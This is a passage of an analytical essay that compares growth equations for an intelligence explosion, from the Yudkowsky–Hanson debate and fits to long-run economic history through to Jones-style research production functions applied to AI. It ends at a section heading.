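Yudkowsky answered that the list describes an AI at one level of intelligence, while the important improvements would change its architecture and raise it to the next level. He compared the AI to someone climbing a ladder. On each rung, the climber's arms grow quickly at first and then hardly at all, so a climber who can't reach the next rung after a few tries almost certainly never will. He argued that since computers are unlikely to work at exactly human speed, each version of the AI would either use up its potential within hours or get stuck for centuries.

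The conclusion depends on how Yudkowsky describes the ladder. His climber's arms almost stop growing, so a rung that is out of reach stays out of reach. In Hanson's model, a hard improvement takes more work, so the AI makes it late but still makes it. Neither had evidence about which description fits the improvement of AI software.

### Folding the feedback in

The two resumed the argument in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. In *Fund UberTool?* (Hanson, 2008), a company asks investors to fund a set of tools that improve one another. Hanson observes that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counts at most three in human history that lasted long enough to change the world economy's growth rate substantially.

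Yudkowsky began with the example of a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives the same sum every year, so the total rises in a straight line, y = mt. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, the equation becomes dy/dt = my, and the total grows exponentially. He argued that past progress resembled a chain of such processes without the reinvestment. Natural selection produced brains, brains developed methods such as science, and those methods produced knowledge and machines. Brains improved at a constant or slightly rising pace under steady selection, and technology grew exponentially or a little faster while brains stayed roughly constant.

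An AI that writes a better algorithm for storing memories could use it to store its own, so that its product becomes part of its mind. Yudkowsky concluded that a chain of differential equations with this kind of feedback should either flatline or blow up. An optimising compiler flatlines because it can speed itself up only once. Gradual growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through a narrow keyhole. He kept the idea in 2013 as a "bottleneck or breakthrough" dichotomy, in which the border between the two outcomes need not be wide.

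Yudkowsky's own example passes through the keyhole, because a bond with reinvested interest grows at a constant percentage rate. Several links that each accelerate would make a stronger case, but he doubted that anyone could solve the resulting equations to describe a real self-improving AI, so the width of the keyhole was a matter of judgement.

Under the power-law equation, if A starts out growing at 100 per cent a year, it rises a thousandfold in about 61 years when p is 0.5, 6.9 years when p is 1, and 1.9 years when p is 1.5. None of these curves is flat, but none is fast in Yudkowsky's sense, which was weeks or hours. For A to rise a thousandfold in four weeks from the same starting rate, p would have to be about 14. A very fast computer might start with a much higher growth rate and need a much smaller exponent, but then the hardware would account for much of the speed that Yudkowsky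 attributed to the shape of the curve.

A commenter named Goetz called the keyhole the most important and controversial claim in the argument. He found the intuition convincing only if the process had no negative feedback, meaning nothing that slows growth as it proceeds, and he thought that unlikely. Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example other than diminishing returns, which he thought the evolution of human brains had almost ruled out. The only example he could suggest was bureaucracy, which expands when an economy is doing well. He didn't expect an AI to have a bureaucracy, and he asked why an AI wouldn't remove any negative feedback it met.

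That answer works for obstacles an AI can remove, but diminishing returns come from the problem rather than from the AI. Yudkowsky argued against them by pointing out that human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and did not take vastly longer to evolve. Hanson thought this evidence was far from sufficient, and Yudkowsky admitted a loophole, that deliberate redesign might face diminishing returns where blind evolution had not. Another comment raised limits such as the maximum capacity of a communication channel. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that levelled off far above the human level would still confirm his prediction. This is reasonable if the prediction is only that AI will become very powerful, but he can then no longer claim that folded feedback has only two outcomes, because growth towards a ceiling is a third.

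### What vetting requires

Hanson saw the 2008 dispute as one about abstractions, which group cases together and ignore their differences. AI has no precedent if the group is "minds that rewrite their own code", but it belongs with farming and industry if the group is "growth that opens up new ways to grow". Hanson judged a grouping by whether it had already taught people something they could not easily have learned from other groupings.

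Yudkowsky quotes Hanson's rule that new theories and mechanisms are very easy to invent, so people should try them out "nearby", on matters they know well, before using them on the distant future. Hanson calls this vetting. In the debate he preferred abstractions that hundreds of researchers had spent decades comparing with data and with one another, though he didn't demand proof and had no fixed rule against unvetted ideas. He said that confidence in an abstraction should depend on how well researchers have vetted it and how far the new case is from the cases where it was vetted.

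Hanson's later post *Vet Abstractions* lists some ways to test an abstraction. One can check which abstract claims hold in examples, or start from patterns in the examples and ask which abstraction fits. If an abstraction should have a symmetry, one can check for it. If two related abstractions cover the same case, one can compare their conclusions. Hanson says his main criticism of AI risk discussions is that they neglect such checks. He admits that there is no general recipe, because academic fields test their abstractions in different ways.

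Yudkowsky asked how many new assumptions an economist could add to a standard model before it no longer counted as vetted. He worried that people would demand vetting only for models whose conclusions they disliked. Hanson answered that vetting is a matter of degree. This is sensible, but it makes the requirement hard to enforce, because two people can agree on it and still disagree about how much confidence a model deserves.

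### Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers

Hanson's own example of good practice was his 1998 paper "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence". Yudkowsky describes its central case as an economy that can turn capital directly into skilled labour by running software copies of human brains. People can consume the economy's output or invest it in more capital of any kind, including hardware and software. Hanson concludes that such an economy would double in months.

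A simplified version shows why growth speeds up:

Y = T K^σ

Y is output, T is technology and K is everything that investment can increase. The exponent σ is the elasticity of output with respect to K. If technology improves at a rate g, K and Y must both grow at g/(1 − σ) for growth to be steady. Investment can't increase the number of human workers, so σ is fairly low today. With σ at one third and g at 1 per cent, the economy grows by 1.5 per cent a year. If machines can do the workers' jobs and σ rises to 0.9, it grows by 10 per cent a year. These numbers are only illustrative, but growth is exponential in both cases.

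The result changes if technology depends on experience. During the debate Hanson said that his paper used the simplest standard model of this kind, "learning by doing", in which productivity rises with the amount of practice. Suppose that T rises as the power λ of accumulated capital, which stands in here for past production, and that the economy invests a constant share of its output. Then

dK/dt = k K^(σ + λ)

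which is the power-law equation with p equal to σ + λ. If λ is 0.2, p is about 0.53 with human workers and 1.1 with machine workers. The standard equation therefore gives growth slower than exponential in the first case and infinite growth in the second. Hanson's paper says that growth from within the economy has much more dramatic implications. It based its main estimates on technology that improves at a fixed outside rate, so that readers would not blame the results on odd features of the model.

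Economists have long used and vetted production functions and learning by doing, which supports including them in this model. But this doesn't establish the model's growth curve, which depends on the values of σ and λ in an economy that nobody has observed. Hanson's choice of a fixed rate of improvement is defensible as a lower estimate, but it isn't evidence that growth will stay exponential.

Yudkowsky mainly objected that the paper included no minds faster than human ones, only more and cheaper labour. Hanson answered that simple economic models use a single quantity for labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training. Yudkowsky thought this lost something important, because a computer a hundred times faster can run either a hundred times as many researchers or the same researchers a hundred times as fast. Its owner will pick whichever works better, so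 the gain must be at least as large as the gain from speeding up the research a hundredfold. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers separately.

This argument is better than the keyhole argument because it doesn't depend on knowing how progress varies with the number of researchers. But it applies only to work that computers do. Experiments and chip factories would still run at their usual speed, so making thinking a hundred times faster may speed up progress by much less.

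Yudkowsky later wrote that leaving faster, larger and better-designed minds out of a model implies that they bring low returns. Hanson replied in a note to the paper that omitting a factor doesn't mean he thinks it negligible, since every model has to leave out important things. Yudkowsky accepted the general point but thought these omissions all made the forecast growth too slow.

### Fitting the data without being tested by them

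Yudkowsky also replied in 2008 that much of a vetted theory may be untested even if it fits history well, because different abstractions can fit the same history. His example was an economic theory in which people create new ideas by combining old ones. In that theory, possible combinations multiply much faster than people can examine them, so the number of people limits progress.

With 100 ideas there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. If researchers can try only 1,000 combinations a year, they have more than enough either way, and their output is the same. We can confirm from the historical record that ideas are more plentiful than people, but we can't tell whether ideas combine in pairs, in threes or not at all. This hardly matters for ordinary economics, but it matters a great deal for predicting what happens when research labour becomes a million times more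 plentiful, because the speed of progress then depends on how ideas combine, which hasn't been tested.

Hanson asked whether this meant that economics was useless as a source of abstractions, or only that Yudkowsky's abstractions were just as good. Yudkowsky said the theory of economic growth might be fine for its own purposes, and that no simple rule could guarantee the right abstraction for predicting the future. He was correct, and this makes a field's long experience a weaker reason to trust what it says about AI. But no rule guaranteed his own abstractions either, and there had been far fewer attempts to test them. For example, the sizes of chimpanzee and human brains fit accelerating returns to better brain design, but they also fit steady returns.

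### The Lucas critique

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* also uses an example from economics to explain why Yudkowsky expected old growth curves to fail. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised forecasts based on the Phillips curve, which linked lower unemployment to higher inflation. That relation had been observed in years when the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Federal Reserve accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the relation shifted. Lucas concluded that to predict the effects of a new policy, economists should model the causes that stay the same when the policy changes.

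Yudkowsky questions a chart by Kurzweil in which Moore's law continues unchanged even after a $1,000 computer can match a billion human brains. He argues that if engineers produce the trend, it should change once the engineers are different. He imagines minds that think a million times faster than people and so experience a year every 31 seconds. It would be strange if they still took 18 months of ordinary time to produce their next generation of chips.

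Yudkowsky's example is persuasive about the direction of change, but he doesn't claim that it establishes the shape of the growth curve. He says one might doubt that progress would be even roughly hyperbolic. He predicts only that computers doing the research would improve much faster than Moore's law, unless chips became much harder to make at just that moment. He argues that any smooth rise in difficulty steep enough to prevent an explosion would also have kept human engineers from achieving exponential progress.

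That last step depends on how much effort engineers put in. Moravec's exponent of 2 assumes a constant workforce. If effort had to grow as fast as computing power to keep the growth exponential, the same history implies an exponent of only 1 after automation. For chips, effort grew far more slowly than computing power, which favours Yudkowsky. He suspects that in many sciences exponentially growing investment produces only a constant amount of progress each year, though he blames this on how large research communities work rather than on problems getting harder.

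The Lucas critique also counts against Hanson's historical comparisons. Yudkowsky calls this approach the "outside view", meaning that it forecasts from similar past cases instead of from the details of the new one. It works well for predicting when people will finish their Christmas shopping, because this year's shopping resembles last year's. For AI, people disagree about which past cases are similar. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose the arrival of farming and industry, and an online critic chose past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which had come true. Hanson's comparison suggested that the next economy would double every week to a month, which Yudkowsky thought was more precise than anyone's knowledge allowed.

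But showing that an old curve will break doesn't establish which curve will replace it. An exponent of 1.1, an exponent of 2, and a single jump to a faster exponential would all produce growth faster than Moore's law. Yudkowsky's survey of evidence includes exponential growth in computing, linear gains in chess rating from exponentially more computing power, and a faster-than-exponential surge in European books after the printing press. He takes this variety to mean that no single law covers all returns to thinking.

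The historical test he asks of each side starts with a range of possible curves. Forecasters would drop the curves that history rules out and weight the rest by simplicity and fit. The range should be wide enough that the true curve doesn't later turn out to be missing. This would answer Hanson's 1998 complaint, because the comparison would include simple non-explosive equations from the start. The paper presents this test as an open problem and doesn't carry it out.

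### Hanson's later case

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes at length from Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which gives fifteen reasons to doubt a local explosion, in which one small team and its AI outgrow the rest of the world within days to months. Hanson says this scenario resembles the plot of a super-villain comic. He argues, among other things, that overall design had made only a modest difference in sixty years of AI research, that better hardware seemed to drive better algorithms, and that a few geniuses do not account for most research progress. One reader complained that the works Hanson cites are much less definite than his assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed.

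Most of these reasons concern the size of single breakthroughs and whether one team could keep them to itself. They make a sudden local takeover less likely, but an explosive equation for the whole world economy could hold even if all fifteen were true. The last reason bears most directly on the choice of equation. Hanson says that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work. That would limit the gains from smarter researchers but not from more numerous or faster ones, which are enough for an explosion in Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations.

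## Does the history of growth favour one form?

Hanson wanted growth equations tested on known cases, and the longest known case is humanity. Scholars have estimated world population and world output back into prehistory, and each seems to have fed its own growth for most of that time. Growth has also sped up, from early doublings of world output that probably took millennia to one that took only from 2000 to 2019. A single exponential can't describe that record. Researchers disagree about whether one smooth super-exponential curve describes it better than a few exponentials with jumps between them, and about whether the early figures are good enough to tell.

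### More people, more ideas

In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the population curve that reached infinity in 2026 to 2,000 years of estimates. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, takes their exact date, Friday 13 November, as a joke, but they had a serious reason for choosing a hyperbola. Exponential growth doesn't require people to affect one another, because if two separate populations each grow by 1 per cent a year, so does their total. But people do compete for land and copy inventions. If the copying matters more than the competition, a larger population should grow faster.

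The economist Michael Kremer turned this idea into a model in 1993, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee. More people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. In its simplest form, with a fixed amount of land, the model has three equations:

Y = A P^α

Y / P = m

(dA/dt) / A = g P

Y is output, P is population and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is below 1 because extra people on the same land add less and less output. The second equation is the Malthusian assumption that population grows until income per person is back at a subsistence level, m. In the third, technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people who might improve it. Together they give

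dP/dt = [g / (1 − α)] P²

When α is two thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. The growth exponent is 2 for the same reason as in Solomonoff's and Moravec's models, except that people take the place of computers.

Kremer also tested the model, which none of the early writers on machine intelligence had done with theirs. He assembled population estimates going back a million years and compared the growth rate between each pair of dates with the population at the earlier date:

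growth rate = s P^B + δ + error

Here B measures the scale effect, δ is a constant rate of gain or loss, and the growth exponent p is 1 + B. Growth is exponential if B is zero and singular if B is positive. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) reports that Kremer's estimates of B included 1.22 for data up to 1960, with a standard error of 0.11, and 1.03 in another version. Both are close to the simple model's prediction of 1. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes a similar pattern in economic historian Bradford De Long's estimates, with growth rates rising roughly in line with the size of the world economy.

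This supports the hyperbola, but it doesn't show that larger populations caused faster growth. Population and its growth rate both rose over the long run, but the growth rate would also correlate with anything else that rose, such as trade or literacy.

### A hyperbola with random shocks

David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, saw a flaw in Kremer's statistics. Kremer treated each error as separate from the rest. But a plague that kills a third of the population also slows growth for generations, because fewer people are left to have ideas. Roodman therefore built the randomness into the growth equation itself:

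dY = (s Y^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ Y^(1+B/2) dW

Y is now gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The first term in the bracket is growth from reinvested output, and the second is a steady gain or loss that doesn't depend on size. The last term adds a random push at every instant, where dW is one step of a continuous random walk and σ sets the strength of the push. Roodman chose the power of Y in that term because it makes the equation exactly solvable, and he warns that it may misstate how random history has been.

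His main output series has 36 values, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. Before 1500, he had estimates of average income for only the years 1 and 1000. He filled the gaps by assuming that income rose in proportion with population on a logarithmic scale. For most of its length, the series is therefore largely population data converted into dollars, so it gives little independent confirmation of Kremer's result.

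In the best fit, B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent, so each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the one before. Roodman also fitted the equation to other versions of the data.

| Data | Scale effect B | Growth exponent p | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 0.55 | 1.55 | 2047 |
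| Output since 1 million BCE | 0.63 | 1.63 | 2041 |
| Same, with yearly data after 1950 | 0.52 | 1.52 | 2060 |
| Output since 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's output series since 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 1.52 | 2022 |

Every row has a positive B, so every version of the fit is singular. When Roodman raised or lowered all the figures in line with their uncertainty, B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. The dates at which the fits reach infinity are much less secure. Extending the data from 2000 to 2019 moved the median date from 2031 to 2047, and the date from De Long's series has already passed. For output per person the equation fails altogether, because its median simulated history reaches infinity by 6600 BCE.

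In the preferred version, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. This looks absurdly small because, as Roodman points out, his simulations include random events and uncertain parameters but no uncertainty about the model's structure. Giving even a 1 per cent chance to an equation without a singularity would raise the figure by about 67 orders of magnitude.

Roodman also checked where the equation goes wrong. For each date, he fitted it to earlier data only, simulated thousands of continuations, and noted where actual output fell among them. If the equation were right, the actual values would be scattered evenly across the range, with no pattern from one date to the next. But output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, and the four values since 1990 were all at low percentiles. Output therefore grew faster in the nineteenth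 century, and more slowly in recent decades, than one would expect from hyperbolic growth with ordinary random variation.

Recent growth has fallen well short of the hyperbolic trend. A hyperbola with B at 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, but actual growth had averaged 3.7 per cent a year since 2000. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) describes the earlier fall in doubling times as a near-perfect straight line pointing at the early twenty-first century, and the year in its title is when the pattern ended.

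Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. In one simulation, he let economic activity deplete natural resources, and output collapsed to zero through the same feedback that had driven it up. He concludes that the world economy is probably less stable than the last two centuries suggest, which is a much weaker claim than predicting when output would become infinite. He adds that standard theory explains acceleration more easily than it explains steady growth. To get steady growth, economists usually assume that some input grows steadily.

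### A few exponentials in sequence

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) describes the same history as three long periods of steady exponential growth, labelled hunting, farming and industry. Growth in each period was about a hundred times faster than in the one before. On this reading, the growth exponent is 1 almost all the time, and the acceleration comes from rare shifts from one period to the next.

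A Hanson draft from May of that year sets out the calculations. He used De Long's output series, with newer figures for the oldest populations, which had 54 data points covering two million years. He first fitted a sum of four exponential terms, all present from the start, though a fast-growing term is negligible until it overtakes the others. The fit was good, but it needed an extra term with a 58-year doubling time that corresponded to nothing in particular and seemed only to smooth the industrial revolution.

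His second version used three terms and combined each pair, x and y, with a formula that lets the speed of the transition vary:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is a plain sum. A large value of a makes the economy switch abruptly to the faster mode, and a value close to zero makes the change very gradual. In Hanson's best fit, a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. He thinks this makes sense, because farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while industry and farming improved each other.

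| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Doubling time, flexible transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The average error was 1.8 per cent for the plain sum and 1.7 per cent for the flexible version, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. Hanson's curves have eight adjustable parameters each and a simple hyperbola has about three, so some of the advantage comes from flexibility, but it can't all come from that. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for penalising extra parameters, five more would be justified if they cut the typical error from 10 to about 8.3 per cent. That calculation assumes 54 independent errors, whereas Hanson's errors come in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years. But even with only 15 independent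 errors, a cut to about 6.4 per cent would be enough.

A better defence of the hyperbola is that Hanson tested a version without random shocks. If a run of disasters sets the world back by 300 years, a fixed curve does not adjust, so every later data point counts as an error. In Roodman's equation, which includes shocks, growth resumes from the lower level, and most of the actual series lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. A fair comparison would also need a version of Hanson's modes with random shocks.

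Hanson projected the next growth mode by assuming that it would speed up growth by a similar factor to earlier ones. He counted the evolution of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, as a mode before hunting, which gave him three transitions. In the flexible version, doubling times had shortened by factors of about 160, 240 and 150 across these transitions. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by those factors gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

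The plain sum, which fits almost equally well, gives a range of about three weeks to four years. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, had put the figure between one month and four years. The narrow range of weeks therefore comes from a formula for how modes combine, which the data barely favour, and from a sample of three, one of which isn't about economic output. The flexible version also predicts the timing badly. If the industrial mode had ended after as much growth as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. In the final abstract, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster mode within a century.

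The two accounts are more alike over the long run than their curves suggest. In Hanson's flexible version, output doubled about 16.5 times over the hunting and farming eras, and the growth rate doubled about 15 times between hunting and industry. Averaged over both eras, that is a scale effect of about 0.9, higher than Roodman's. As Roodman observes, a continuing series of such revolutions would also end in a singularity. Over the next few decades, however, a hyperbola implies that growth should already be speeding up, while under Hanson's account the growth rate can stay flat until a new mode begins. The recent slowdown is therefore little evidence against his account.

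Roodman objects to the mechanism implied by Hanson's sum of exponentials. Taken literally, it means that the seeds of industry already existed among our ancestors two million years ago and took until modern times to grow large enough to notice. Hanson offers a more plausible explanation, in which a new growth mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size or density. But his equations don't contain that threshold, so their good fit is not evidence for it.

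### What the early figures can support

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel examines the hyperbolic account's claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Any data set that includes the industrial revolution will show a strong correlation between growth rate and size, so the informative question is whether growth was already speeding up in the thousands of years before the industrial revolution.

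Garfinkel fitted an equation like Kremer's to population data ending in 1700 and found a plausible range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5, so B was not clearly different from zero. He put little weight on this result because he thinks the early data are too poor to support a conclusion either way. He also looked at population histories reconstructed from radiocarbon dates, which show separate surges in different regions. He took these surges as some evidence for distinct accelerations, but gave a one-in-three chance that such data are close to useless for settling the question.

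The historical population figures are weak. Garfinkel describes estimates for most of the world before 1800 as guesswork, and notes that even estimates made in the 1970s of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent. Roodman cites an uncertainty of 75 per cent either way for the year 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BCE. Published series rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, but this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because their compilers often copied or adjusted one another's numbers.

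Garfinkel also suggested that growth within each era may have been irregular, following neither a hyperbola nor a set of exponentials, but held below a rough maximum that depended on how people lived. Nomadic foragers can't accumulate much capital. Farming societies relied on plants and animals for energy, and news travelled no faster than a horse or a ship. Removing such limits would raise the maximum without making growth follow any particular curve. Garfinkel found this the most likely of the non-hyperbolic accounts. It is also the hardest to test, because almost any history fits it.

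In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Roodman objected that it mostly tested whether B equals 1, as Kremer had found, when the important question is whether B is above zero. Any positive value produces a singularity. Garfinkel accepted this. His own range for B rules out Kremer's value but allows 0.4, which still means an exponent of 1.4.

Roodman's second reply was that judging how well a curve fits requires specifying what the errors should look like. If the errors may take any form, every curve fits perfectly, because anything the curve misses can be counted as error. For example, if an S-curve levels off in 1950 but the population keeps growing, every later error is positive, which shows that the curve has the wrong shape. An explicit model of the errors makes such failures visible, as Roodman's did for the nineteenth century.

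Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that growth accelerated before industrialisation, even if the data contain large errors. On one set of figures, the world grew about fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, taking the population from 4 million to about 52 billion, several times today's total. But he conceded that the argument depends heavily on the population figure for the year 1. If that figure is too low and population only doubled between 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold rise between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, which is quite believable. The calculation also can't distinguish between the two main accounts, because Hanson's, in which a slow hunting mode is followed by a faster farming mode, is also consistent with it.

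Christiano also thought the hyperbola deserved a higher prior probability. An account with three exponentials has to specify when each takes over and how fast it grows, so even someone who finds the general idea attractive should give any particular set of values a low probability. Garfinkel answered that simplicity isn't the only consideration, because industrial societies differ from farming ones in energy, education, institutions and organised research. Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes a jump less likely, because their combined effect would look smooth unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel thought they had changed within the same few centuries, and that some had set off others, as when high British wages encouraged inventors to replace labour with coal-powered machines. Both positions are reasonable, and a better curve fit to the existing data would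 not settle the disagreement.

One could test part of this more easily by generating artificial histories from Roodman's equation, fitting Hanson's exponentials to them, and seeing how often three distinct modes appear even though the underlying process has none. If they appear often, the apparent revolutions in the historical record are weak evidence of real ones.

### Growth by equal steps

Productivity data offer another comparison, starting much later, when the figures are better. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, and economists often use it as a measure of technology. They usually assume that it grows exponentially. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds instead that it rises by about the same amount each year, whatever its level, which corresponds to an exponent of zero in the power-law equation. An index that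 starts at 100 and gains 2 a year grows by 2 per cent at first but by only 1 per cent once it reaches 200.

*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports strong evidence for the same result across countries and periods. Its statistical comparison selects equal steps even when they are assumed to be unlikely at the outset, and professional forecasts follow the same pattern. Such comparisons need long series because the two forms are hard to tell apart until productivity has grown a lot. A straight line and an exponential with the same endpoints differ by only about 6 per cent halfway through if productivity doubles over the whole period, and by 25 per cent if it quadruples.

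The finding doesn't directly contradict the other accounts, because population and capital also raise world output. But when AI modellers use A for efficiency, it is closer to productivity than to output, and the best recent evidence on productivity favours slower-than-exponential growth. Over longer periods, Philippon finds that the steps became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. This resembles Hanson's account, with straight lines in place of exponentials, and leaves open what would make the steps larger again.

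### From people to machines

One part of the feedback that drove human growth has already stopped working, which makes it harder to apply the fitted curve to AI. According to a comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Kremer's relation held until perhaps two centuries ago, then failed because richer people stopped having more children. Kremer had adjusted his model for this. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and, as Roodman reports, had halved by 2020.

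If population stays constant instead of responding to output, Kremer's third equation makes technology grow at a constant percentage rate, and the exponent falls from 2 to 1, even though the way people have ideas hasn't changed. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* says the most plausible models have diminishing returns to research, so that even exponential growth needs a growing population. Those models are consistent with steady growth since 1880, but they produce super-exponential growth if more output leads to more people.

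The slowdown is therefore evidence against hyperbolic growth as a general law of output, but not against the feedback that may have produced it. If computers can do research as people do, more output could again lead to more researchers, and faster than through births. Whether this would bring the exponent back above 1 depends on how much research the extra computers accomplish, which can't be estimated from population history.

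Roodman's estimate of 0.55 also does not transfer to AI models. It summarises the combined effect of births, land, investment and invention on world output, while most AI models track capability or efficiency. It is based on a history in which the world economy never grew by more than a few per cent a year. Open Philanthropy has used growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year, about ten times the current rate, as a mark of transformative AI. Roodman's equation gives a 50 per cent chance that growth will reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2043, but it contains nothing about computers. The forecast extends the old feedback past the point where births stopped rising with income.

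Christiano drew a more cautious lesson from history, which most of these problems don't affect. He treated accelerations as somewhat random events, on a timescale set by how long the economy currently takes to double. Growth has accelerated often enough that another acceleration within the next few doublings is a serious possibility, whichever curve describes the earlier ones. A modeller who proposes a super-exponential equation for AI therefore has some precedent for it. Christiano used history to reject the assumption that the future will resemble the last few decades, but did not claim that it makes an explosion soon very likely. He thought the rest of the forecast should come from looking at the technology.

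Christiano's argument is a sensible use of the record, but the recent past weakens it. The argument requires measuring time in doublings, and the past sixty years, in which growth did not accelerate, contain about three of the roughly fifteen doublings since 10,000 BCE. Those years are a much smaller share of the record when measured in calendar time. The argument also supports acceleration in general rather than a hyperbola in particular, so it gives no reason to prefer an exponent of 1.5 to a single jump to a faster exponential.

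How much warning people would get depends on which of these happens and how fast the new sector grows. Christiano imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. By the time it made up a tenth of the economy, it would be adding roughly 5 percentage points to annual growth. A sector that doubled every year would take nearly seven years to grow from 1 per cent of the economy to half of it. At Hanson's projected doubling time of about two weeks, the same growth would take three months.

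## What does economic theory justify?

Growth theorists use the idea production function to model how much research extra computers would accomplish. This equation gives the rate of new discoveries as a function of research effort and the existing stock of ideas. Most recent models of AI research use a version that economists developed in the 1990s to explain steady growth in economies where people did the research.

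### Romer's equation and Jones's repair

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer proposed a model in which research is the source of growth. In its simplest form,

dA/dt = δ L A

Here A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The factor A is there because any number of people can use an idea at once, so every researcher builds on everything already found. A constant number of researchers then produces a constant growth rate, δL.

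This works only if the power of A is exactly 1, and the observation that researchers build on earlier ideas doesn't imply that value. The equation also implies that doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate.

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this last prediction, known as the scale effect, conflicts with the record of industrialised countries. Their research workforces had multiplied since the 1950s, while their growth rates had not. Charles Jones's modified equation has two more exponents:

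dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work and time spent on coordination, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by only 1.52. The exponent β, which is above zero, accounts for "fishing out", where researchers find the easy ideas first. Dividing the equation by A gives a growth rate of δ L^λ A^(−β), so if β is 0.5 and L stays the same, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 29 per cent. Setting λ to 1 and β to zero gives Romer's equation.

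Growth is steady when the rise in L^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(−β), which means that A grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. This ratio, called the return to research or r, is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of research effort. In an interview with Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell cited a finding that over the last century research inputs had to grow three times as fast as productivity. That makes r about one third for the whole economy.

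Economists preferred Jones's version because it fits the flat growth rates and works for any β above zero. Jones accepted the drawback that long-run growth depends on population growth, which the model doesn't explain. Steady growth in A still requires a special condition, that the research workforce grows at a steady rate. Economists can observe whether this holds, but they had to assume Romer's exponent of exactly 1 without evidence.

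### When AI supplies the researchers

Ord sets out the step that makes Jones's equation explosive. Suppose AI does all the research, and let A stand for the efficiency of AI software instead of the general stock of ideas. The amount of research labour is then the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by efficiency:

L = C A

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

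If C is fixed, this is the power-law equation with p = 1 + λ − β. The growth exponent p exceeds 1 exactly when λ > β, or equivalently when r > 1.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then p is 1.1 and r is 1.2. When efficiency doubles, the same chips supply twice as much research labour, which multiplies the speed of progress by 1.52. The larger stock of ideas multiplies it by a further 1.41, so progress becomes 2.14 times as fast. Because A has only doubled, its percentage growth rate is 7 per cent higher. If A starts out growing at 100 per cent a year, it doubles in eight months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in five years and becomes infinite after ten.

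The value of r determines which side of the threshold a model is on, but not how fast the model moves away from it. Since p − 1 equals β(r − 1), the same r can give very different dates depending on β. The table uses the same starting growth rate throughout.

| λ | β | r | p | Thousandfold rise by | Infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | year 5.0 | year 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.05 | year 5.8 | year 20 |
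| 0.12 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.02 | year 6.5 | year 50 |

From a period of steady growth, we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β, so even a perfect estimate of r from such a period would not determine when the model reaches infinity.

The step L = C A also assumes that people contribute nothing. If human and AI labour instead add up, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises total research labour by only s per cent, where s is the share that AI supplies, and the exponent p becomes 1 − β + λs. In the example, p is 0.8 when AI does half the work and passes 1 only when AI does more than five sixths. So p changes during the transition even if λ and β stay constant, and a modeller who used 1.1 from the start would begin the acceleration too early.

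### Automating research task by task

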